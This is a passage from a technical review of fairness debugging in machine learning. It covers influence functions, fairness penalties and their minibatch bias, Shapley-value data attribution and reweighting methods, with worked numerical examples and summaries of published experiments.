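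Simulations in *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) produced such shifts. The paper examined reweighting, a common fairness method that gives training records different weights. The simulations varied group sizes and how common the predicted event was. Under some conditions, reweighting reduced underestimation for one group while introducing it for another. Overall accuracy was essentially unchanged, so it would not have revealed the shift. The pattern held for six kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to neural networks.

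Loss and fairness do not always conflict. Li and Liu prove that, under mild conditions, some reduction in the weights of training records lowers the estimated fairness gap without raising the estimated loss. One condition is that the gradients of the two measures are linearly independent, which means that neither is a multiple of the other. At the optimum, the gradients of all the training records sum to zero, so reducing the weights of some records can push the parameters in any direction, provided the records are varied enough. When the gradients of the two measures are linearly independent, at least one of these directions lowers the gap without raising the loss. If a classifier already has the lowest possible held-out loss, the gradient of that loss is zero, so the condition fails and the theorem does not apply.

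### Thresholds and their substitutes

The chain rule doesn't give useful influence scores for a classifier that approves everyone with a probability of at least 0.5. A tiny change in the parameters shifts every probability slightly but almost never moves anyone across 0.5, so approval rates stay the same. The derivative of the real demographic parity gap is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the formula would give every training record an influence of zero. Accuracy has the same problem, which is why influence functions aimed at errors use log loss or another smooth loss.

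The usual solution for demographic parity is to compare average predicted probabilities instead of approval rates. Sattigeri and colleagues do this, as does *What Data Benefits My Classifier?* (Chhabra, Li and colleagues, 2024). For equal opportunity, Li and Liu compare the groups' average losses among people whose true label is favourable. The 80/20 example is directly relevant here because their target is a difference in loss.

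A substitute can move in the opposite direction from the real gap. Suppose everyone in group 1 scores 0.90, while half of group 0 scores 0.45 and the other half 0.95. The score gap is 0.20 and the approval gap is 50 points. After a removal, the scores in group 0 become 0.52 and 0.70. The score gap grows to 0.29, but the model now approves everyone, so the real gap is zero. A steep curve around the threshold would follow the decisions more closely than the average score does, but nearly all of its derivative would come from the few people close to the threshold, which makes the estimates unstable.

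Some substitutes differ from the gap even without a threshold. *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints* (Wang, Wang and Liu, 2022) uses a relaxed measure that adds up the scores in each group, subtracts one total from the other and divides by the size of the whole dataset. If 120 older and 80 younger applicants all had a score of 0.5, this measure would be (60 − 40)/200 = 0.1, although the groups' average scores are equal. With groups of equal size, it is half the difference in average scores. In their experiment on the Adult dataset, Wang, Wang and Liu resampled the data to balance the groups.

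Influence functions may still be useful for fairness, but someone has to check the real gap after retraining. Li and Liu acknowledge that their substitute differs from the real measure. They add two adjustable constants to their method and choose the values by measuring results on validation data.

### Gaps that change sign

Most of these studies use the absolute value of the gap. Its derivative equals that of the signed gap, with the sign reversed if the gap is negative, so the influences still add up. But the estimate fails when a removal is large enough to take the gap past zero. Suppose the lender's gap is 0.25 and a subset has a total influence of −0.40. The estimated absolute gap after removing the subset is −0.15, but an absolute value can't be negative. If −0.15 is the correct signed gap, the new model favours younger applicants by 15 percentage points.

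Sattigeri and colleagues note that the absolute value is non-differentiable only at zero, and that a gap of exactly zero is rare in practice. That is true of the starting model, but removing records can still change the gap's sign. They prove that deleting every record whose removal should narrow the gap minimises the linear estimate of the gap. Because this estimate can go below zero, such a deletion may overshoot zero by a lot. In their experiments, deleting only the most influential records worked better, and they chose the number by measuring the gap on validation data. The linear estimate also becomes less accurate as deletions accumulate, so overshooting may not be the only reason that deleting fewer records worked better.

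Wang and colleagues note that the sign of the gap can flip after a single optimisation step. Li and Liu handle this by requiring the total influence to equal the negative of the original gap, because a larger reduction would make the unprivileged group the privileged one. It would be simpler to estimate the signed gap and then take its absolute value.

### How accurate the sums are for groups

Influence functions are most accurate for small changes to the training data, but fairness debugging involves deleting whole slices of it. Koh and colleagues tested how accurate the estimates are for larger deletions. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets, for tasks including predicting hospital readmission, filtering spam and recognising handwritten digits. For each dataset they built 1,700 subsets, containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training records. Many consisted of similar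 records, such as those that shared a feature value or formed a cluster, because the approximation should be least accurate when these are deleted together. They then retrained the model without each subset.

The estimates ranked the subsets well, with a rank correlation between estimated and actual effects of 0.89 to 0.99 across all the datasets and targets. Errors in the estimated size of the effects could be large, and the estimates were usually too small, except for groups with negative influence on test loss. Koh and colleagues found much the same with groups that arise naturally, such as all the examples written by one crowdworker. They could not fully explain why the rankings were so good, and they constructed counterexamples where the correlation does not hold.

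In linear regression, influence functions underestimate the effect of even a single record because, as Hu and colleagues point out, the true effect equals the influence estimate divided by 1 − h, where h is the record's leverage. With a leverage of 0.01, the estimate is 99% of the true effect, but with a leverage of 0.4 it is 60%. Influence functions therefore underestimate the effects of the most unusual records most, and ranking by influence can miss the most influential record. Amplification makes the error larger for groups. For two identical records with a leverage of 0.4 each, the summed estimate is a fifth of their joint effect.

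Koh and colleagues measured predictions and losses, and the high correlations they found may not carry over to gaps, because a gap is a difference and the errors in its two parts need not cancel. Suppose the estimated changes in average score are +0.05 for group 1 and +0.04 for group 0, while the true changes are +0.06 and +0.08. Both estimates have the right sign but are too small, which is the usual pattern. But the estimated gap grows by 0.01, while the true gap shrinks by 0.02.

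Li and Liu removed each of 500 randomly chosen records in turn from the Adult dataset and retrained a model each time. Influence functions predicted the changes in both loss and their smooth substitute for the equal opportunity gap with high precision. When they deleted groups of 250 records, the predicted and actual changes remained highly correlated for both measures, but the errors grew. Influence functions thus behaved similarly for fairness and loss in this test, although it used only one dataset and compared the estimates with the smooth substitute instead of the real gap.

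### A second-order correction

Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, add the next term of the expansion. Apart from scaling factors that depend on the fraction of data removed, their estimate is

Σ_{i ∈ S} δ(zᵢ) + Σ_{i ∈ S} Σ_{j ∈ S} ∇F(θ̂)ᵀH⁻¹HᵢH⁻¹gⱼ,

where Hᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of record i's loss. The double sum contains a term for every pair of records. It accounts for the fact that deleting record i changes the curvature of the training loss, and therefore how far deleting record j moves the parameters. The first sum grows in proportion to the fraction of the data in S, while the second grows with the square of that fraction. The correction is negligible for one record in a large dataset but can be considerable for a slice.

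In the two-batch example, this formula changes the estimate for each batch from −0.104 to −0.140, and the estimate for both from −0.208 to −0.354. The separate estimates now sum to −0.281, and the remaining 0.073 comes from pairs with one record in each batch. The joint estimate is still half the true effect of −0.706, because the omitted higher-order terms are large when 12 of 17 records are removed.

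Basu and colleagues tested the correction with logistic regression on images of handwritten digits, deleting between 1.6% and 60% of the training data. For random groups containing more than 36% of the data, the correction almost always improved the estimates' correlation with the true effects by more than 40%, but it helped little for small random groups. For groups of images of the same digit, it improved the correlation by at least 15% at every size. In a neural network with two hidden layers, neither the corrected nor the original estimates correlated significantly with the true effects of removing groups.

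The improved estimate is no longer additive. Because it includes pairs of records, ranking records by their individual scores no longer finds the best group, so Basu and colleagues solve an approximate optimisation problem instead. On artificial data, the groups they found had higher influence than those chosen by simple ranking, though they judged this with the same second-order estimate and not by retraining. Fairness does not cause this non-additivity, since their target was the loss on a test example. Pradhan and colleagues' tool, Gopher, can use either version of the estimate with a fairness gap as its target.

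### Aiming at the gap directly

Additive influences make it possible to choose training weights by linear programming. Li and Liu let wᵢ be the amount by which they reduce record i's weight, from 0 (keep it) to 1 (delete it), and solve

minimise Σwᵢ, subject to Σwᵢδ_fair(zᵢ) = −F and Σwᵢδ_loss(zᵢ) ≤ 0.

The program finds the smallest total reduction that should close the gap without increasing loss. Both constraints are linear only because the influences on fairness and on loss each add up over training records. Li and Liu then retrain the model with the new weights. They compared the method with several others on four datasets, including Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. In most cases it narrowed the gap while accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly, and in a few, fairness improved greatly but accuracy fell a little. Most of the other methods reduced accuracy noticeably.

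Chhabra and colleagues use a simpler procedure, in which they delete the records with the most harmful influence and retrain the model. They tested it on four datasets (census records, bank customers, celebrity photographs and online comments), deleting up to 5% of the training data to reduce either loss or the demographic parity gap. Targeting loss raised accuracy by 10% on the bank data but did little on the other three datasets. Targeting the gap reduced it considerably, especially where it started out large, while deleting the same number of random records did not.

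Chhabra and colleagues also tested the method on data that an attacker had corrupted to make models less fair. The attacker added false records amounting to 10% of the training data. These records resembled those of chosen people but had the opposite label. The researchers then deleted up to 10% of the records.

| Dataset | Gap before the attack | After the attack | After deletion | Accuracy after the attack | Accuracy after deletion |
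|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.117 | 0.268 | 0.005 | 66.5% | 65.0% |
| COMPAS | −0.281 | 0.168 | 0.048 | 65.2% | 65.4% |
| Drug use | 0.371 | 0.501 | 0.142 | 66.5% | 65.7% |

The gap fell in all three datasets, but the German Credit result is weaker than it looks. About 70% of the people in that dataset are good risks, so a rule that approved everyone would be about 70% accurate and have no gap. On COMPAS, the attack reversed the gap and made it smaller in absolute terms. When the attack instead chose its targets at random, deletion reduced the gap on German Credit and the drug data but slightly increased it on COMPAS, from 0.060 to 0.082 in absolute terms. Chhabra and colleagues also aimed only to improve the model, not to identify the false records, so a smaller gap does not show that the deleted records had caused the damage.

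Sattigeri and colleagues computed each training record's influence on the score gap in validation data, then adjusted the model as if they had deleted the 500 most influential records. They did this without retraining, by adding the estimated change H⁻¹g directly to the parameters. They chose the number of records and a scaling factor to make the validation gap as small as possible. On test data, the demographic parity gap fell from 0.18 to 0.01 between men and women in Adult, and from 0.22 to 0.01 between Black and white people in Californian data on public health insurance. This shows that influence functions can find a change to the parameters that nearly removes a gap. Deleting the same 500 records and retraining might have a different effect, and fairness debugging defines responsibility by the effect of retraining.

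Wang and colleagues come closest to comparing the two targets directly. They ranked training records by influence on the gap or on loss, discarded some, and trained new models with a penalty on the gap. On the Adult dataset, the two rankings gave similar accuracy as long as more than 20% of the data remained. When less than 40% remained, pruning by fairness produced a much smaller gap, although the gap grew again below 10%. Pruning by fairness also narrowed the gap between men and women when the model predicted whether a person in a photograph was smiling. On comments labelled for toxicity, it reduced the gap between racial groups but left the classifier uninformative once less than 20% of the data remained, while pruning by loss kept accuracy relatively high.

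This comparison is flawed because the two methods removed records in opposite orders. Pruning by fairness discarded the records with the least influence first, while pruning by accuracy discarded those with the most influence first. The choice of target may therefore not explain all of the difference in the gaps.

Later methods build on the same scores. *Selective Data Expansion for Model Performance* (2024) uses them to decide which new data to collect. It fits a regression that predicts a record's influence on fairness from its features, applies the regression to records outside the training set, and adds those with the highest predicted influence. *IFFair* (2025) weights training records according to the difference in influence between groups. It reports a better balance between fairness and accuracy than earlier reweighting methods in tests on seven datasets with two networks and four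 fairness measures.

The formula needs group membership only for the held-out data, because a training record's gradient g_z depends on its features and label. *FairIF* (Wang, Wu and He, 2022) uses this in a two-stage training method that requires sensitive attributes only for the validation set. This is useful when an organisation cannot record the race or religion of everyone in its training data but can collect it for a small sample.

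### Language models

Researchers applied influence functions to bias in language before large language models became common. Basu and colleagues cite 2018 work by Brunet and others that used influence functions to study the origins of bias in word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers.

Sattigeri and colleagues trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to recognise toxic comments. They measured the gap in toxicity predictions between comments that annotators had marked as relating to Muslims and all other comments. With a linear classifier on top of BERT, their adjustment reduced the gap from 0.246 to 0.011. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on toxic and non-toxic comments, fell from 58.4% to 57.1%. Training with a penalty on the gap reduced it only to 0.185, with a balanced accuracy of 57.5%. With a more complex classifier, the adjustment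 reduced the gap from 0.261 to 0.008 and the penalty reduced it to 0.054. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50%, so all of these classifiers were weak and had less accuracy to lose than strong ones would.

They kept BERT's own parameters fixed and computed influence only for the added classifier, or for four to ten extra input tokens that they trained. Their scores therefore cover only the labelled comments used in the final stage of training, and cannot trace a bias to the books and web pages on which BERT was first trained.

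Tracing a bias that far back takes much more computation. BERT's standard version has about 110 million parameters, so its full Hessian would have about 12 million billion entries. Approximations avoid storing this matrix, but they still need a gradient for every training record. In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider influence functions too computationally demanding to be practical at large scale. They propose comparing learned representations of the training examples instead, and train those representations specifically for attribution.

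A target is arguably easier to choose for a language model than for a lender's classifier. One could take pairs of prompts that differ only in the group they mention and measure the average difference in the log-probability of a stereotyped continuation. That difference is already smooth, so there is no threshold to replace with a smooth approximation, and its first-order influences would add up over training documents for the same reason as before.

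## Models trained with a fairness penalty

A model trained on log loss alone has an objective with one term per record, however unfair its predictions are. This changes when developers add a fairness penalty, so that the model minimises

J(θ) = ℓ(z₁, θ) + … + ℓ(zₙ, θ) + λG(θ)².

Here G is the difference between the two groups' average scores in the training data, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Deleting a record removes its own term and also changes how much every other record in its group contributes to G, which complicates influence functions. This dependence between records also causes problems when a model trains on small batches.

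### A term for every pair of records

Let pᵢ be the model's score for record i, and let n₁ and n₀ be the numbers of training records in the two groups. As before, G = Σᵢ aᵢpᵢ, with aᵢ = 1/n₁ in group 1 and −1/n₀ in group 0. Squaring this gives

G² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼpᵢpⱼ.

The penalty has a term for every ordered pair of records, including each record paired with itself, so 2,000 records give four million terms. Deleting one record removes the 3,999 terms that contain it. It also reduces n₁ or n₀ by one, which rescales every remaining term that involves a record from the same group. The deletion also changes the penalty's gradient for scores in the other group, because the derivative of the penalty with respect to a score pᵢ is 2λGaᵢ, and G depends on every record.

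Suppose a bank predicts a credit score by multiplying an applicant's years in their current job by a single number θ. It chooses θ to minimise squared error plus 12G² on four invented records.

| Record | Group | Years in job | True score | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

The minimum is at θ = 1, where the gap between the groups' average scores is 2 − 1 = 1. The model predicts record A exactly, so in ordinary linear regression deleting it would not change θ. But deleting A here leaves both groups with an average of one year in the job. The training gap is then zero for every θ, so the penalty has no effect and θ rises from 1 to 5. If the groups in the evaluation data still differ by one year on average, their score gap also rises from 1 to 5.

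Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the penalty is an average of terms that each depend on one record. Their relaxed parity measure, which ignores the group sizes, satisfies the assumption. They also consider the covariance between group membership and score,

(1/n) Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)pᵢ,

where s̄ is group 1's share of the data. This looks like a sum over records, but deleting anyone changes s̄. With two groups, the covariance equals s̄(1 − s̄)G, so it involves the group sizes after all. Wang and colleagues state that a record's influence through the covariance is half its influence through the relaxed measure. That is true only if the groups are equally large. If group 1 makes up 60% of the data, the weights sᵢ − s̄ are 0.4 and −0.6, not 0.5 and −0.5.

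### Influence functions without separate terms

The usual derivation of an influence function changes the weight of one record's loss, and a pairwise penalty offers no single term to reweight. Deng, Tang and Ma (2024), in *A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss*, replace the missing derivative with a difference. They compute the gradient of the whole objective at the current parameters, once with record i and once without it:

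dᵢ = ∇J(θ̂) − ∇J₋ᵢ(θ̂).

dᵢ then replaces the record's own loss gradient, so the estimated change in the parameters after deleting the record is H⁻¹dᵢ. Both gradients in dᵢ use the original parameters, so no retraining is necessary. If the objective is a sum over records, the terms for the other records cancel and the result is the ordinary influence function.

In the bank's example, the ordinary formula estimates that deleting A has no effect, because A's own loss gradient is zero. The difference d for A is 24 and H is 48, so the new formula moves θ from 1 to 1.5, which is in the right direction but far short of the correct value, 5. Most of the error comes from H, which still includes A and the penalty. Replacing H with the Hessian for the remaining three records, which is 6, gives a change of 4 and moves θ to 5. This estimate is exact here because the objective is quadratic.

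Deng and colleagues tested their method on three kinds of model. Cox regression predicts the time until an event such as death and compares each person who has the event with everyone still at risk at that moment. Node embedding represents the members of a network as lists of numbers. Listwise ranking puts items in order of relevance to a query. In each case, they deleted one object at a time and compared the estimated effects with the actual effects of retraining without it. They also compared two rounds of retraining with different random seeds to see how high a correlation was achievable.

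| Task and dataset | Correlation of estimate with retraining | Correlation between two retrainings | Speed-up over retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox regression, METABRIC | 0.997 | 0.997 | 593× |
| Cox regression, SUPPORT | 0.943 | 0.955 | 1,097× |
| Node embedding, Karate | 0.407 | 0.419 | 1.87× |
| Ranking, Mediamill | 0.823 | 0.999 | 20× |
| Ranking, Delicious | 0.906 | 0.999 | 236× |

Deng and colleagues say that the method matches retraining in every setting. That seems accurate for the first three rows but overstated for ranking. They did not test a fairness penalty or the deletion of groups of records.

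A squared gap in average scores has a derivative with respect to each record's weight if the group averages are weighted, so that a record can count fractionally. Raising the weight of record i in group 1 changes that group's average score m₁ at the rate (pᵢ − m₁)/n₁, where pᵢ is the record's score and n₁ is the number of records in the group. The chain rule then gives the record's influence on the parameters. Like other first-order influences, these influences add up over training records, even though the objective is not a sum over records.

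However, the summed estimates can be inaccurate for small groups. If the model is held fixed, deleting k of a group's n₁ records changes the group's average score by n₁/(n₁ − k) times the summed estimate. When a deleted slice contains half of a small group, the estimate is therefore only half the actual change, and retraining can add further error.

### A test on models trained to be fair

The closest test on a fairness penalty comes from research on unlearning, which means removing people's data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. In *Fair Machine Unlearning*, Oesterling, Ma and colleagues (2023) use logistic regression with a penalty that compares people from different groups who have the same true label. The penalty sums the differences in their scores, divides by the number of cross-group pairs and squares the result, which expands into a sum over sets of four people.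 They observe that the penalty "entangles the influence of data points", so existing unlearning methods do not apply.

Their update computes the difference in gradients for all the deleted records at once, and uses the Hessian for the remaining data. This version gave the right answer for record A. They tested it on COMPAS, Adult and a survey of high school students, with race as the protected attribute, and deleted up to 20% of the training records. The equalized odds gaps were close to those of models retrained with the penalty, but less close as more records were deleted. The update was 2 to 20 times faster than retraining.

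When the deletions removed almost all of the minority group from the Adult dataset, the gaps varied widely between runs, even with full retraining, because too few people remained to estimate the group's average reliably.

These results suggest that removal estimates can work for penalised models, at least for logistic regression. But Oesterling and colleagues compared the overall fairness of updated and retrained models, and did not check whether the update ranks records or slices correctly by removal effect, which fairness debugging needs. Their penalty can also miss violations of equalized odds because it adds the gaps before squaring. A gap favouring one group among people who repaid can therefore cancel a gap favouring the other group among defaulters.

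Some developers set a hard limit on the gap instead of penalizing it. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) argues that this makes the model's design easier to understand, because a penalty trades accuracy against fairness in an opaque way. A limit that the model only just meets acts like a penalty whose weight, λ, depends on the data, so deleting a record can also change λ. *Constraint-Aware Influence Estimation in Deep Constrained Learning* (2026) addresses influence estimation for neural networks trained under constraints.

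### Why small batches exaggerate the gap

Neural networks usually learn from small random batches of training data. The average loss in a batch equals the average loss in the full data on average, so the errors tend to cancel over many steps. A squared gap behaves differently. Suppose each batch contains b₁ random people from group 1 and b₀ from group 0, and let Ĝ be the gap in the batch. The mean of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance, so

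E[Ĝ²] = G² + v₁/b₁ + v₀/b₀,

where v₁ and v₀ are the variances of the scores within each group.

Suppose half the people in each group score 0.9 and the other half score 0.3. The true gap is zero, and the scores in each group have a variance of 0.09. In a batch with one person from each group, the gap is ±0.6 half the time and zero otherwise, so the squared gap averages 0.18.

| People from each group in a batch | Average squared gap | True gap that would have the same square |
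|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.0225 | 0.15 |
| 32 | 0.0056 | 0.075 |
| 512 | 0.00035 | 0.019 |

The extra term also has a gradient, which pushes the scores of 0.9 and 0.3 towards each other. If the people who score 0.9 are the ones who repay, the penalty makes the model less accurate without reducing any gap.

The bias is larger when the groups are unequal in size. A batch of 64 with only six people from one group has about three times the bias of a batch with 32 from each. A small batch may also contain nobody from one group, which leaves the gap undefined. If a group makes up 20% of the data, about 17% of random batches of eight will miss it.

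*Metrizing Fairness* (Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn, 2022) proves that, for a broad family of fairness measures, penalties computed from samples are too high on average. The pairwise expansion shows that this bias comes from pairing each record with itself. These self-pairs make up one in eight of a group's own pairs when a batch contains eight of its records, but only one in a thousand when the full data contain 1,000 of them. Rychener and colleagues remove the bias by averaging only over pairs of different records, which requires at least two records from each group in every batch.

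In a simulated regression task with batches of four, the biased version stopped improving after about 500 training samples, at a relatively high test loss. It needed batches of 50 to keep improving, while the corrected version did well with four. On data about drug use, batch size strongly affected the accuracy and fairness of the biased version but hardly affected the corrected version's results.

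Another approach is to fix the number of people from each group in every batch. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) shows that this gives unbiased estimates of the gradient of the gap, G. But the gradient of the squared gap is 2G∇G, and estimating G and ∇G from the same batch makes the estimate biased again. Estimating them from two independent batches would avoid this.

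### How FERMI removes the bias

Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021), in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*, use a penalty that also depends on the overall approval rate. For two groups and yes-or-no predictions, it equals

G² · s̄(1 − s̄) / (r(1 − r)),

where r is the model's average approval probability. This is the squared correlation between group and prediction. For the lender's approvals it would be about 0.066. Because r is in the denominator, using two independent batches would not be enough to remove the bias.

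Their method, FERMI, relies on a way of rewriting squares. For any number G,

G² = max over w of (2wG − w²).

With G = 0.25, the expression equals 0.04 when w is 0.1 or 0.4, and reaches its maximum, 0.0625, when w is 0.25. For a fixed w, the expression is linear in G, so it is a sum of one term per record, minus a constant. A random batch therefore gives an unbiased estimate of it, even if the batch contains only one record. FERMI applies the same idea to its full penalty, with a table of auxiliary numbers in place of w. After each batch, it adjusts the model to lower the objective and the auxiliary numbers to raise it.

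In the simple version, w acts as a running estimate of the gap, built up over many batches. In the example with scores of 0.9 and 0.3, the true gap is zero, so once w reaches zero the penalty no longer pushes the scores together.

Lowy and colleagues prove that, under some smoothness conditions, FERMI converges with any batch size to a point where the gradient is close to zero. The model at that point need not be the best possible one. They trained logistic regression on the Adult data with batches of 1 to 64 people, and FERMI had the best trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity at every batch size tested. With batches of one, the competing methods did no better than replacing some predictions at random with the most common label. FERMI did almost as well with batches of four as with the full data. In another test, they hid the gender of 90% of the training records, and FERMI's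 results were only slightly worse.

*Stochastic Differentially Private and Fair Learning* (2022) extends the method with privacy protection, and *f-FERM* (2023) extends it to a wider family of penalties. Many developers still compute the penalty directly on each batch, which *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) describes as standard for penalties of its kind. This introduces a bias, but it is small when batches are large. In an experiment in *fairret* (2023), the average penalty was close to its value on the full data at batch sizes of about 1,024 and above, and the researchers used 4,096 to be safe.

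FERMI rewrites the objective as a sum over records, but this works only while w and the group shares stay fixed. It computes the group shares once, from the whole training set. Deleting a record changes those shares, and retraining changes w, so the effects of deletions still do not add up. An influence function for a model trained this way would have to account for both changes.

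## Giving each training point a share of the gap

The effects of removing training records do not add up, but one can always divide a total effect into shares that do. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing what a team earns when each member's contribution depends on who else is present. Researchers now use it to divide a model's accuracy, or its fairness gap, among training records. Other methods fit an additive formula to the results of many retrainings. Both approaches give each record a single number, from which one cannot tell how the record interacts with others.

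### Shapley's rule

Let v(S) be the fairness gap, on fixed evaluation data, of a model trained on a subset S of the n training records in D. The *Shapley value* of record i is

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ_{S ⊆ D∖{i}} [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|),

where C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size that leave out i. There is a simpler way to describe the same number. Put the records in a random order and add them to the training set one at a time, retraining after each. The Shapley value of record i is the average change in the gap when it joins, over all possible orders.

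In any one order, the gap starts at v(∅) and ends at v(D), so the changes along the way sum to v(D) − v(∅). Their averages must have the same sum:

φ₁ + … + φₙ = v(D) − v(∅).

This proof requires only that v have a value for every subset, so it works for accuracy, a signed gap, an absolute gap or a ratio of approval rates. Predictive parity may be undefined for some subsets, because the models trained on them may approve nobody in one group.

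Shapley values also have a property called additivity, which applies to sums of measures rather than unions of training subsets. For two measures u and v, a record's share of u + v is its share of u plus its share of v. Its share of the equal opportunity gap is therefore its share of one group's approval rate among people who repaid, minus its share of the other group's.

In the earlier example with two faulty batches of 6 records, either batch is enough to keep the gap at 1. If the batches are the team and the 5 favourable records are always present, whichever batch joins first raises the gap from 0 to 1, and the other changes nothing. Each batch comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a share of 0.5. If the batches have only 3 records each, the gap appears only when both are present. The batch that joins last then raises it from 0 to 1, and each share is again 0.5.

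| | Share of each batch | Effect of removing one batch | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batches of 6 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Batches of 3 | 0.5 | −1 | −1 |

The shares are the same in both rows, but removing one batch leaves the gap unchanged in the first row and eliminates it in the second. A Shapley value is a fair way to divide credit or blame for the whole gap, for example among companies that supplied data. It does not predict how the gap would change if a record were deleted from the current training set, which is what someone debugging fairness needs to know.

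The shares also depend on how the records are grouped. Suppose one of the batches of 6 arrives as two files of 3. The intact batch now gets a share of 2/3, and the two files get 1/6 each. Splitting the batch has reduced its six records' combined share of the gap from 1/2 to 1/3.

### Nearest neighbours as a shortcut

Exact Shapley values require a model for every subset of the training data. Sampling random orders reduces the work, but Karlaš, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over End-to-End Machine Learning Pipelines*, report that it can still take an hour for 1,000 records. Their tool, Datascope, replaces the model with a k-nearest-neighbours classifier, which predicts the most common label among the k most similar training records. It accepts any quality measure of the form

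u = w · Σⱼ u_T(ŷⱼ, zⱼ),

where ŷⱼ is the prediction for evaluation record zⱼ, u_T is that record's term, and w depends only on the evaluation data. Karlaš and colleagues call such measures additive. Accuracy qualifies, as do false negative rates. So do the signed demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps, if each term includes the weight for that person's group. Predictive parity does not, because its denominators change with the predictions.

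Datascope needs the measure to be a sum over evaluation records so that it can handle them one at a time. A training record's share of the total is then the sum of its shares for each evaluation record. For a single evaluation record, the prediction depends only on the k nearest training records in the subset, so the algorithm can count the subsets that lead to each prediction without listing them. With k = 1, a training record in the subset decides the prediction exactly when every nearer record is absent. If the measure were not a sum, the algorithm would need the predictions for all evaluation records at once for each subset, and this counting would no longer work.

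Suppose an applicant would repay, and the three training records, from most to least similar, have favourable, unfavourable and favourable labels. With k = 1, their shares of the correct prediction are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3, which sum to 1. Removing the most similar record would make the prediction wrong, but removing either of the other two alone would not change it.

Equalized odds doesn't have the required form. Karlaš and colleagues calculate the difference in true positive rates between the groups with the highest and lowest rates, do the same for false positive rates, and define equalized odds as the larger difference. They use the full training data to determine which difference is larger and which two groups produce it, then assume that both choices stay the same for every subset. This leaves a difference between two rates, which is a sum with fixed weights. As printed, their formula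 divides both groups' counts by a single group size, which is correct only when the groups are the same size. Giving each group its own weight inside the sum would correct this.

For the lender's classifier, the differences are 10 points among applicants who repaid and 25 among defaulters, so Datascope would use the 25-point difference. If better data reduced that difference to 5 points, the equalized odds gap would be the 10-point difference among applicants who repaid, but Datascope would still use the smaller difference among defaulters.

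Karlaš and colleagues tested this on samples of 1,000 records from Adult and from Folktables, a newer and larger census dataset. They flipped each training label with 50% probability, then corrected the labels in the order Datascope ranked them. Correcting labels to improve accuracy sometimes increased the gap between men and women. Correcting them to improve equalized odds, and recalculating the shares after every correction, kept the gap low while accuracy rose. The gap increased only near the end, because even the fully corrected data produced an unfair model. Without recalculation, the fairness shares sometimes became misleading partway through. Datascope was 100 to 1,000 times faster than sampling for logistic regression, and up to 10,000 times faster for boosted decision trees.

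However, its shares are for the nearest-neighbours classifier, not the model that the developers will use. Karlaš and colleagues warn that the substitute may fail for models that rely on strong global properties, such as the balance of the population. This weakness may matter more for group gaps than for accuracy.

### Reweighting records by their shares

*Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver, 2023) uses the same shortcut in a tool called FairShap. FairShap calculates each training record's share in classifying each evaluation record correctly, then averages these shares within each group and true label. Subtracting one group's average from the other's gives the training record's share of the equal opportunity gap. FairShap then gives more weight to records that narrow the gap. On the Adult dataset, with 34,189 training records,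 calculating the weights took about 13 seconds.

They trained boosted decision trees with these weights and compared them with two alternatives. One used shares of accuracy, and the other gave the same weight to all records with the same group and label. The table shows the average equal opportunity gap over 50 random splits of the data.

| Dataset and groups | No reweighting | Accuracy shares | Equal opportunity shares | One weight per group and label |
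|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, age | 0.224 | 0.193 | 0.024 | 0.040 |
| Adult, sex | 0.451 | 0.452 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.184 | 0.184 | 0.027 | 0.028 |

Both kinds of share add up over training records, but the accuracy shares barely affected the gap. This supports the view that the problem with loss-based methods is their target rather than additivity. The last column is less favorable to FairShap, since a much simpler method did almost as well without valuing individual records.

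Accuracy fell by 1.3 points on Adult and COMPAS and by 1.9 on German Credit. On German Credit, a score that weights good and bad risks equally also fell, from 0.524 to 0.373. Approving everyone would do about as well on German Credit, so the improvement in fairness there is not very impressive.

Accuracy shares did better in an experiment on photographs. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver trained a network on a large, biased dataset to classify faces as male or female, and calculated the shares using a smaller dataset that they considered fair. Without reweighting, the network recognised 89.6% of the men and 63.5% of the women, a gap of 0.26. Reweighting by accuracy shares reduced the gap to 0.09, and reweighting by fairness shares reduced it to 0.03. Both raised overall accuracy. The gap consisted entirely of extra errors on women, so reducing errors also removed most of the gap.

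They also tried deleting the records with the worst shares, retraining as they went. Fairness improved significantly after they had deleted about 5% of the data on COMPAS and about 10% on German Credit. Influence functions worked well on Adult but poorly on the other two. Shapley values can therefore be useful for choosing which records to delete, even though they do not measure the effect of any particular deletion.

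### Adding up scores for a set of records

The records with the highest scores are often nearly identical, so *DIVINE* (Bhatt, Chien and colleagues, 2021) chooses a set that maximises the sum of its members' scores plus a bonus for variety. The scores can be Shapley values, but the paper's fairness experiments mainly use influence functions. These experiments measure unfairness as the sum of the absolute differences between groups in true positive rate and in true negative rate.

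Among the law student records, the eight with the highest scores were mostly those of men who had passed their first year despite low admission test results. The more varied set also included women who had failed despite high test results and good grades. On COMPAS, deleting the 10% of records with the most harmful influence reduced unfairness by almost 70% and accuracy by 2%, both measured on the training data.

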